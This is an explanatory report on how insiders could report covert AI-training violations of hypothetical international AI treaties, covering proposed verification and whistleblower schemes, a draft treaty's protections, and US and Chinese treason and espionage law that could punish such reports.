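# Insider reporting of AI treaty violations when disclosure counts as treason

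## What is insider reporting of AI treaty violations, and why would war change it?

Insider reporting of AI treaty violations occurs when a person with direct knowledge of a state's secret AI work discloses that it breaks an international agreement the state has joined. People working on arms control have long hoped that insiders would report forbidden weapons programmes, but states have punished those who reveal such secrets. No agreement limiting AI development yet binds any state, so nobody has reported a breach of one. The available evidence comes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the history of espionage, and secrecy law, and it applies only partly to AI.

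An insider might be an engineer who runs the network at a data centre officially used for weather modelling. The engineer's government has joined a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs. It has told the treaty body, the international organisation that checks compliance, about every large data centre in the country except this one. While tracing a fault through the job logs, the engineer finds several thousand chips training a single model, two months into a run that already exceeds the cap. In peacetime, the engineer could write to the treaty body, at the risk of losing their job and perhaps being prosecuted. But the country is at war, and an enemy state is also a party to the treaty. The treaty body may have to share the letter's contents with that enemy, and a prosecutor can call the letter treason.

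Besides engineers, insiders include the researcher who designs the model, the contractor who lays the power line, the supplier who ships the chips under a false label and the official who signs the incomplete declaration. An engineer can see what the machines are doing but may not know what the government has told the treaty body, while the official knows what the declaration leaves out but may never have looked at a training log. How much either can prove alone depends on what the treaty forbids.

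### What an agreement might limit

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it needs chips, electricity and buildings, which can be counted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a model agreement between the United States and China. Each side could carry out a training run above a set amount of compute only if it declared the run in advance and accepted monitoring. Large models would remain legal and only hiding them would be a breach, so the engineer's logs would prove little until somebody compared them with the government's declarations. Under a flat cap, as in the example, the logs alone would be enough to show a breach.

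Other rules would cover what the chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on models, data and code. One example would require developers to test how much a frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing the model on a large scale. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) mentions that a state might have to show that it is not turning civilian computing over to military use or building a superintelligence, a system whose abilities would far exceed those of people.

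An agreement could also forbid certain lines of research, such as the search for training methods that need less compute. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms let a given amount of compute produce more, so a run within the limit may yield the capability that the limit was meant to prevent. But this research may need only a small team and a modest number of chips, which leaves little for an outsider to count. A ban on it would probably depend on insiders more than any other rule would.

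A covert AI programme is AI development that a state hides because it has joined an agreement that forbids or limits such work. Secret projects that the agreement allows are not covert in this sense. Armies and intelligence agencies will keep running such projects under any realistic treaty, and an insider who exposes one reveals a state secret but not a violation. Insiders can find it hard to tell which kind of project they are working on.

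### Why satellites and chip tracking may miss it

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. States do some of this from a distance, using satellites and intercepted signals, which arms controllers call national technical means. A large AI data centre looks like a good target for these methods because it draws a lot of power, needs cooling, and uses chips from a supply chain with few firms.

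A picture of a building does not show what the computers inside are computing. Daley notes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state that can run a forbidden job at night on a declared site does not need to build a secret one. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral methods, which need no cooperation from the state under scrutiny, are of limited use here. These methods can show roughly what another state has invested in computing and power, but not reliably what it does with them. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the weaker supplements to a verification system.

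Counting chips helps, up to a point. A register of chips can be wrong from the start if a state held back part of its stock before the counting began, and it can become wrong later if chips end up somewhere unexpected. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that holds, inspectors have to watch small sites as well as large ones. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, and a state that rents computing power abroad can keep evidence of a violation off its own territory. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent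 says* (2026).

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Until research advances considerably, a determined state could probably get round all three. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies, which depend on people and need little new technology. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend more on insiders than one signed later.

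Baker and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in whistleblower programmes, whose value depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A large training run needs many people, but it is uncertain whether any of them would report a violation. War presumably makes people more loyal, or at least more careful.

A detection system that catches a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model supplies information but, in Daley's phrase, "not a warning". Missiles and stocks of nerve agent are different, because inspectors can find and destroy them years later. The engineer in the example has only until the run ends, perhaps a few weeks, to report it.

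### Whistleblower, leaker, defector, agent in place

People use several words for an insider who discloses information, and the choice of word often implies a judgment. Three questions distinguish the cases more usefully: who receives the information, whether the insider stays in the job, and whether the home state ever consented to the reporting channel, either in a treaty it joined or in its own law.

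| Label | Who receives the information | Does the insider stay? | Did the home state consent to the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Anyone who might act on the wrongdoing: a domestic inspector, the treaty body, sometimes the press | Either | Sometimes |
| Leaker | The press or the public | Often, until someone identifies the source | No |
| Defector | Another state | No, the insider leaves for that state | No |
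| Agent in place | A foreign intelligence service, in secret | Yes | No |

A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports wrongdoing, whether through an official channel or outside it. The term overlaps with labels such as "leaker" and "defector", which describe where the information goes or where the insider ends up. A leaker who goes to a newspaper is also a whistleblower only if the leak exposes wrongdoing, such as a treaty violation. The defectors who exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme were also whistleblowers, because they reported a treaty violation.

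The engineer could be given all four labels within a month for disclosing the same logs. Suppose the engineer sends the job logs to the treaty body under the treaty's reporting clause. That is whistleblowing through a channel to which the home state agreed. An official at the treaty body, on loan from the enemy's intelligence service, asks for more, and the engineer goes back to work and sends it. The engineer may believe that this is still a conversation with an international organisation, but the security police at home will see an agent in place. When no inspection follows, the engineer gives the logs to a journalist and becomes a leaker. Then the police start asking questions, and the engineer escapes across the border and becomes a defector when the government there offers protection in return for a full account.

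Of the three questions, the one about consent has the answer most likely to change. A government can ratify a treaty with a reporting clause and never amend its secrecy laws to match. It can also accept the clause in peacetime and suspend it as soon as a war starts, making it a crime to report what an insider could lawfully have reported before. An insider who relies on the state's consent has to know whether it still holds, but a state running a covert AI programme has a strong reason to keep that unclear.

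Who receives the report matters for the treaty as well as for the insider. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as separate layers, and describe intelligence work as more adversarial and harder for third parties to verify. If the engineer talks to the treaty body, its staff can ask questions and share the answers with all the parties. If the engineer talks to a foreign intelligence service, the other parties may hear only that a government at war with the accused has a source it cannot name.

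War makes each of these choices harder. The recipient of the report may be the enemy, or an organisation in which the enemy has a seat. Governments classify more of their work, borders close, and the penalties for disclosure rise. Much of this can happen before any fighting starts, because a state that expects a war guards its AI work as it would during the war.

### International AI agreements in late 2026

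There is one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which states began to sign in Vilnius in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the size or capability of the models a state may train, so an insider of the kind described here would have nothing to report under it.

The most prominent call for something stronger comes from the United Nations. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate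 and verify the risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Even with verification, a framework for managing risk need not forbid anything. Guterres is leaving office after a decade, so most of the work will fall to a successor (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

Singapore has proposed a more formal instrument, a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued at the General Assembly in September that it was too late to ask for a pause and that the world needed institutions to set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention usually sets aims and institutions first and leaves hard limits to later protocols. Even if negotiations began soon, it would probably take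 years to produce a rule that an engineer could catch a government breaking.

The two states that matter most for such a rule have so far taken only smaller steps. President Trump told the same General Assembly that Washington would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Their governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel connects the two governments, and an employee of either could not use it to lodge a complaint.

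Trump and Xi went a little further when they met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. This promise covers the use of AI systems but doesn't limit building them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

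## What do proposed AI agreements ask insiders to do?

People have proposed using insiders to check treaties since early in the nuclear age. In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing disarmament, but nobody had a convincing way to search countries of that size for hidden bombs. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a study of how inspectors might catch secret weapons production. It discussed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report forbidden work to an international inspectorate. It also reported polls from several countries on whether people would make such reports.

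At about the same time, Lewis Bohn, an analyst who had worked at the RAND Corporation, argued for "non-physical" inspection, which meant questioning officials and scientists about hidden weapons, perhaps with lie detectors. He reasoned that if a government hides a weapon in a cave, the people who put it there still know where it is. In the physicist Leo Szilard's *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a story that also sets out a disarmament plan, informants who expose hidden weapons collect large rewards.

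In the early 1990s, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, revived the idea of relying on ordinary citizens and scientists to report their own state's violations, usually called societal verification. He wanted the treaty to require each member state to pass a law giving its citizens both the right and the duty to report violations to an international body, so that reporting would be legal at home.

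Critics have long objected that closed societies would not allow citizens to report violations. A government that jails people for talking to foreigners can refuse to pass Rotblat's law, or pass it and ignore it. The result may be worse than leaving one country unwatched, because the treaty would expose small lapses in open societies, where citizens report freely, while missing large ones in closed societies, where they stay silent. A supporter can answer that a refusal to pass the law would at least warn the other parties before they signed, but a government that passed the law without intending to keep it would give no such warning.

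The AI proposals of the past few years reuse most of these earlier measures, including legal protection, rewards and the questioning of scientists, but they mostly drop Rotblat's duty to report. They allow insiders to report and are meant to make reporting safer, but they include no punishment for insiders who stay silent.

### Visits to a building the state cannot watch

Baker and colleagues describe the whistleblower's role in more detail than anyone else writing about AI. They start from the problem that a state can block or alter a whistleblower's message before it arrives, as well as punish the whistleblower afterwards. Encryption protects a message on its way across the internet, but it doesn't help an employee who works under a camera or whose computer the security service has already tampered with. So they propose that employees deliver their reports in person.

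1. The verifier, which could be the treaty body, opens an office near the employer's premises and controls its physical security.
2. The state regularly sends employees there, whether or not they have anything to report. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation does not give a whistleblower away.
3. Each employee privately reads what the state has declared about the work that employee does.
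4. The employee says whether the declaration is true, and can report other violations within limits that both sides have agreed in advance.
5. If the scheme offers rewards, the verifier pays only after confirming the report from another source.

The third step needs some care because the declarations, which might include training code or a record of how the state divided its computing power between projects, are secret. In a low-tech version, the state loads them onto a personal computer for the employee to read. A representative of each side watches the employee but cannot see the screen, so the verifier never reads the code and the state never learns which parts the employee focused on. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them, and uses it to check that the state has made the same claims elsewhere.

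This step also means that an insider need not know that anything illegal is happening. For example, an engineer who remembers two thousand chips running a training job in March can see that a declaration listing those chips as idle that month is false, even without knowing what the treaty allows. Many more people could catch such a false declaration than could recognise a treaty violation on their own.

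The limits on disclosure are meant to make the scheme acceptable to the state. An employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to look for more, but could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code outside a system that protects them. The two sides would also agree on the questions the verifier may ask, so that the state can find out from its own employees whether inspectors are trying to learn trade secrets. But this also gives the state a legitimate reason to question employees after their visits, when a whistleblower would least want to speak to a security officer.

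The state also decides whom to send. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the list against publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and ask whether the number of staff is plausible. Any impostor the state sends could also reveal the deception. These checks should work well for prominent AI researchers, but probably badly for the engineer at the undeclared weather-modelling centre, who has published nothing and whose workplace is on no list. Some suppliers also have too many staff to send them all. Baker and colleagues mention that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people, so visits would be mainly for the most relevant employees. Others might use Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom, if nobody is watching them closely.

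Even a visit that goes to plan may not protect the whistleblower. Suppose forty engineers visit in a month, and the verifier then asks the state about a job that only three of them could have seen. The police then have only three people to question. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier can ask for an explanation, concentrate its checks on one site, seek more intrusive access and, in an extreme case, demand that the state switch off its AI clusters during the investigation. Even asking for an explanation may reveal to the state that somebody has talked.

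Speed is a separate difficulty, because an employee who visits twice a year could easily report a forbidden training run too late for anyone to stop it. According to Baker and colleagues, parties can usually speed up verification by checking more often, but the cost rises roughly in proportion.

Besides loyalty, Baker and colleagues worry about compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that each person sees only a fragment. A state could confine a violation to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Baker and colleagues concede that everyone in the group might then lie successfully, and that rewards, training and offers of asylum might not overcome a major state effort to prevent disclosure. Having insiders read the state's declarations helps against compartmentalisation, since even a fragment may contradict a false statement. But a careful state can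 write its declarations so that they look true to each person who sees only a fragment.

Automation could shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a treaty might require AI systems doing engineering work to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the removal, which would itself be worth reporting.

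### What Article X promises

A visit scheme has to be part of a treaty. The fullest draft of one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The weather centre would clearly violate the treaty.

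Article X of the draft covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information. It also covers family members and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. To be protected, an insider must act in good faith and provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Parties must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, criminal proceedings, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Non-disclosure agreements would have no force against a protected report.

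The draft's treaty body, the Coalition Technical Body, would run confidential reporting channels that an insider could use anonymously. Each state would set up domestic channels that connect to them. Parties would also offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and arrange secure transit.

The authors say they are repairing a defect in nuclear arms control. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection system protects informants from their own governments, so they have only whatever protection domestic law gives them. Article X would put the protection in the treaty, much as Rotblat wanted, but without Szilard's rewards. According to the commentary, states could add payment, but this might look like paying citizens to defect.

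Article X goes much further than Rotblat's idea by protecting people who give information to the coalition "or a Party". An insider could therefore report directly to another government and still be protected. Read literally, the clause would commit the United States not to prosecute an American engineer who gave Beijing credible evidence of an American violation, and China would make the same commitment about its own engineers. An agent in place could also be a protected whistleblower. A defence ministry seems unlikely to accept the clause as written. The article does not explicitly protect insiders who leak to a newspaper, even if the same evidence would have qualified them for protection had they taken it to the treaty body.

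Article X also does not specify who decides whether a report was credible and the whistleblower honest. A prosecutor in the whistleblower's own country could argue that neither condition was met, and that the protection therefore never applied.

### Following a report through the draft

Suppose the engineer works in China or the United States and sends the job logs to the Coalition Technical Body. Article X requires the body to protect the engineer's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary. Two paragraphs later, the same article requires the body to give the United States and China, one of which the engineer has accused, all the information it receives or generates, without filtering or withholding any of it.

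A lawyer could try to reconcile the two provisions by arguing that a name is not information about compliance, but the wording gives this argument little support because "all information" has no exception for identities. An anonymous report can also contain clues to who wrote it. If only four people can open those job logs, sending them to the accused government nearly identifies the engineer.

The drafters' commentary on another article describes a possible remedy: originator control, a rule in intelligence sharing that stops a recipient from passing material on without the supplier's permission. If the treaty body needed the engineer's permission to forward the logs, the two provisions would be more compatible. But the United States and China would then no longer see everything, and the drafters think both will insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis.

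Under the draft, any party can follow up the report by requesting a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve the request by consensus. No clause removes an accused member's vote, so either state can block an inspection of its own territory. If the council approves, the state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspectors also need the accused state's approval.

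The drafters modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. A state has no right to refuse. Yet Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever requested such an inspection. A better voting rule would remove the veto, but it would not guarantee that any state dared to use the procedure.

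The same veto could block enforcement of the engineer's personal protection. A state that arrests the engineer breaches Article X, and the draft refers that breach to the Executive Council. The council can call for sanctions or other measures only if it first finds a violation, which again requires consensus. An American or Chinese whistleblower would therefore depend on the vote of the government that made the arrest.

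The draft protects insiders least in the two countries whose AI programmes matter most to the treaty. An insider in Brazil, for example, would be better protected. Brazil would have no seat on the council at first, so it could not vote down an inspection, and it would have no automatic right to everything the treaty body received.

The agreement's drafters would probably reply that neither power would sign without a veto. They offer the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and they say it has to accommodate both powers' strategic interests. Other parties can also draw conclusions from a veto. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, and that other parties could presume the refusal hides something worse.

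But that presumption can mislead. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn about his regime's security apparatus and use that knowledge to attack it. A state at war would have similar reasons to keep inspectors out of a data centre, even if no one was training a forbidden model there.

The draft's research bans also conflict with its whistleblower clause. It forbids states to share prohibited research and requires them to amend their laws so that they can punish people who carry it out. An engineer who copies training code as proof may be spreading material the treaty is meant to contain. Article X bars criminal action over a protected report but does not similarly require states to amend their secrecy laws.

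### How the other proposals differ

Harack and colleagues are the most sceptical about relying on people. They worry mainly about the trade-off between transparency and security, because information that proves compliance may also help an enemy. Engineers can build a monitoring device that reports only whether a rule was kept, but a person could reveal anything else they know. Harack and colleagues conclude that methods based on personnel face a much more severe trade-off than hardware does and may be poorly suited to sensitive programmes. They would use such methods alongside hardware. The disclosure limits in the visit scheme are meant to address this objection, but nobody can enforce limits on a conversation as reliably as limits on the data sent through a cable.

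Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and ready within a year, with guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They also value human witnesses for their flexibility, because an employee can say whether a developer is honouring a loosely worded safety commitment, which no chip sensor could measure. Their estimate assumes that governments have the political will to cooperate, and it is a better guide to how soon a programme could open than to how soon frightened employees would trust it. A surveillance-proof channel is also the hardest part of the design. For closely watched employees, Baker and colleagues propose a building that the employees can visit only if their government sends them.

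In an earlier proposal, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) classed whistleblowers as national technical means, alongside satellites, because other countries could attract them with little or no access to the suspected state. But they acknowledged that a determined state might physically or digitally stop employees from making contact, and suggested regular in-person meetings, an idea they credited to Baker. A scheme that depends on such meetings needs the suspected state's permission, which is easy to miss when whistleblowers are classed with satellites. Wasil and colleagues also named secrecy and a small organisation as obvious ways to evade the scheme.

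In a 2026 paper, Scher examines how states could verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research, where there may be few chips to count. Scher lists 28 mechanisms and informally ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. The paper recommends anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. A treaty body may never collect a fine from a state, so it would have to find the money elsewhere.

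Several of Scher's other mechanisms are meant to get people inside a programme to speak. World leaders could declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. Scher's precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An order like this comes closer to Rotblat's duty than anything in the draft treaty, but a leader who had personally approved a covert AI programme could issue one for show. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, but concedes that this would not work against a highly competent adversary.

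The proposals disagree over how to question people who have not volunteered anything. Scher would fund research on lie detection, reviving Bohn's idea from the 1950s, but admits that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Scher and Thiergart want interviews in a neutral setting with guarantees of safety. The draft treaty and Scher's later paper would both let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers, but an insider would then have to report a violation in front of the government they were accusing.

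### What still works if the state refuses

Every scheme mixes measures that the accused state must permit with measures that other states could carry out alone.

| Proposal | What it needs from the accused state | What others could do without its consent |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Honest staff lists, regular visits, declarations for employees to check | Receive online reports from people under light surveillance; pay rewards; grant asylum |
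| Scher and colleagues | No prosecution, entry for inspectors and, if it sits on the council, its vote | Receive anonymous reports; grant asylum to those who get out; gather intelligence |
| Scher and Thiergart | Access to staff for interviews | Offer asylum; run channels that resist surveillance |
| Scher | Interviews, search warrants, sincere orders from its leaders | Offer rewards and family asylum; run anonymous channels; gather intelligence |
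| Wasil and colleagues | Regular meetings with employees | Offer rewards; run anonymous channels |

Most of the measures that would make reporting safe are in the middle column and depend on the state's cooperation. Without it, an insider has no private room to speak in, no declaration to compare with the job logs and no promise of immunity. Baker and colleagues say a whistleblower programme could run without cooperation, but important parts of it, such as regular interviews with employees, could not.

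The right-hand column may be enough for a well-placed person who can reach an unwatched computer or a border. It also closely resembles how intelligence services already recruit, by offering money, a new life abroad and a secret way to make contact. Baker and colleagues expect states to tolerate a formal whistleblower programme because states may see it as legitimate, unlike espionage. The programme keeps that legitimacy only as long as the state agrees to it.

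## When does the law treat such a report as treason or espionage?

Suppose the engineer at the weather-modelling centre writes to the treaty body, gives the site's location and attaches a week of job logs showing the forbidden training run. The engineer takes no money and contacts no foreign government. In Russia, sending this letter could be treason even in peacetime. In the United States, it would probably be a lesser secrecy offence, at least until a war began. In Britain, the maximum sentence could be two years or life, depending on what prosecutors could prove about a foreign power.

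### Treason in the United States

The US Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or siding with its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. Crane and Pearlstein, in *Treason Clause*, explain that the framers defined the crime narrowly because repressive governments had used treason charges to silence opponents. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the accused must also intend to betray the country. It reversed the conviction of a man who had met a German soldier on a secret mission in the United States, because prosecutors had proved the meeting but not that he gave any help. The engineer could argue that the letter was meant to make the government keep its word rather than to betray the country.

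The word "enemies" narrows the crime further. According to Vladeck (2017), a country is an enemy in this sense only if the United States is at least in an armed conflict with it. Americans who spied for Moscow during the Cold War were therefore not legally traitors. In *United States v. McWilliams*, a court rejected the parts of a treason charge that concerned help given to Nazi Germany between 1933 and 1940, because Germany did not become an enemy until December 1941. An American who told a rival power about a secret training site would not commit treason unless the United States was in an armed conflict with that power, however bad relations were.

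After that, the letter puts the engineer at greater legal risk. The treaty body is not an enemy, but if an enemy country has a seat there, prosecutors could argue that the engineer was using the body to pass information to that country. The letter would not even have to arrive. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) cites an 1863 case in which the court reasoned that a person who sends important intelligence to the enemy has given aid and comfort even if somebody intercepts the letter on the way.

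Prosecutors have charged only one person with treason since 1954. Lawyers often blame *Cramer* for making the crime too hard to prove, but Crane disagrees because the government brought nearly a dozen treason cases after that decision and won almost all of them. Crane thinks prosecutors found easier charges. They tried Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, accused of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, for conspiracy to commit espionage, and an appeals court refused to give them the safeguards of a treason trial. Pearlstein is less comfortable with this practice. The *Cramer* court warned that Congress could not abolish the two-witness rule "merely by giving the same offense another name", but lower courts have mostly avoided saying when that has happened. They look for an element that differs between the two crimes and usually find one. The engineer's lawyers could raise this argument but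 would be unwise to rely on it.

### The Espionage Act

A charge under the Espionage Act of 1917 is more likely. Section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, makes it a crime to wilfully pass national defence information to anyone "not entitled to receive it", with a maximum sentence of ten years. Because the section covers any unauthorised recipient, it applies to a letter to the treaty body as well as a leak to a newspaper. The information does not have to be marked classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly to include "the related activities of national preparedness", which would surely cover a large military AI training run.

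Prosecutors must also show that the engineer had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help any foreign nation. The second half of that test is a serious problem for anyone reporting a treaty violation, because the report is meant to give the other parties evidence that the United States is cheating, and that evidence helps all of them, including allies.

Mulligan and Elsea note that this requirement applies to information but not to documents and other physical material. An engineer who attaches the job logs may therefore be easier to convict than one who describes them from memory, although the logs also give the treaty body much better grounds for believing the engineer.

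Section 794 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, covers what lawyers call classic spying and allows a sentence of life in prison or, in some cases, death. The recipient must be a foreign government, a faction or armed force in a foreign country, or any "representative, officer, agent, employee, subject, or citizen" of one. The list omits international organisations, so the engineer has a reasonable argument that the section does not apply. But the staff of a treaty body are all citizens of some country, and the section also covers information that reaches a foreign government "indirectly". Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body would have to pass everything it received to both the U.S. and Chinese governments, so an American engineer who had read the draft would know that the letter would reach the Chinese government.

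The engineer's state of mind might still be a defence. The section requires intent or reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, and Mulligan and Elsea read *Gorin* as requiring bad faith towards the United States. A jury might not find bad faith in someone who wrote only to inspectors their own government had agreed to. The defence is plausible, but courts do not seem to have ruled on it in a case involving arms-control inspectors.

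In peacetime, a death sentence under this section requires a further finding that the disclosure led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned a subject such as nuclear weapons, war plans or another "major element of defense strategy". A government willing to break a treaty for a training run could easily describe the run in those terms.

Subsection 794(b) applies only in time of war. It allows the death penalty without the extra finding, and it covers publishing as well as private communication. Almost any information about the public defence that might be useful to the enemy is enough. It is stricter on prosecutors in one respect, because they must prove that the accused intended the information to reach the enemy. Knowing that it might should not be enough, although a wartime jury may not care much about the difference. An engineer who asked the treaty body in writing to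 keep the letter from the enemy's delegates would have some evidence of not intending the enemy to see it.

Two narrower offences could apply to particular insiders. Section 798 of Title 18 protects classified information about codes and the interception of communications, so it might cover a training site that belongs to a signals intelligence agency. Section 783 of Title 50 applies to government employees who give classified information to someone they have reason to suspect represents a foreign government. An inspector on loan from a foreign ministry could well count. Mulligan and Elsea give a maximum sentence of ten years for each offence.

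None of these offences has an exception for disclosures in the public interest. Some prosecutions of self-described whistleblowers have failed, but Mulligan and Elsea found that no defendant had won an acquittal on the grounds that the public needed the information.

### Reporting through the proper channels

American officials would answer that the engineer had a lawful alternative. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes how that alternative works for employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies.

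1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. Such concerns include serious violations of law and false statements to Congress.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to send it on to the intelligence committees of Congress.
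4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or distorts it, the employee may go to the committees directly, but only after telling the head of the agency and following that person's security instructions.

This procedure could work well if an agency had hidden its training run from Congress. Committee members could demand answers, cut off money and perhaps stop the run. A member could also reveal the violation on the floor of the House or Senate, where the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

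Complaining to the committees works badly if they already know about the programme and approve of it. The engineer has then told only people who already knew, and the agency knows who complained. The law provides no further step, since courts cannot review how an agency handled the complaint. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, three weeks can pass before a legislator sees the complaint, and the training run may be over by then.

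This procedure does not cover reports to the treaty body. The main law against retaliation, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, lists who may receive a protected disclosure from staff and contractors: supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the congressional intelligence committees and their members. DeVine notes that protection does not extend to giving classified information to the media or a foreign government. The law also deals with firing, demotion and other job decisions, which matter little to someone facing a charge under section 794.

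Some employees may not know that the domestic route exists. *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* (Wagner, August 2026) reports that an inspector general criticized the secrecy agreements that staff sign at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. At the time, the Trump administration was considering a standard secrecy agreement for the whole government.

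### The same letter in China, Russia and Britain

Chinese law can punish the engineer severely even without a war or an enemy. Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an institution, organisation or individual outside the country, which includes a treaty body headquartered abroad. The normal sentence is five to ten years, rising to life in especially serious cases, and Article 113 permits the death penalty if the crime does particularly grave harm to the state and the people. Prosecutors do not have to show that the engineer wanted to hurt China. In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that bear on national security and interests, so the logs need not be officially secret.

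Article 110 punishes people who join an espionage organisation or accept a task from one. The sentence is ten years to life in all but minor cases. An unprompted first letter to the treaty body should not qualify. But if an official there replies asking for another month of logs, and the Ministry of State Security believes the official works for a foreign intelligence service, an engineer who agrees may have accepted a task without realising it. Article 113 allows a death sentence for this crime too.

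China's 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to cover "documents, data, materials, and items" related to national security, in addition to state secrets and intelligence. This wording fits job logs well. The law also lets the security authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they think the person might endanger national security abroad. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people in secret posts to get approval before they travel, and restricts their travel and employment for a period after they leave the post. These rules might stop an engineer from leaving China to report from abroad. Article 41 of the Constitution gives citizens the right to expose officials who break the law, but they must take their complaints to the relevant state organs.

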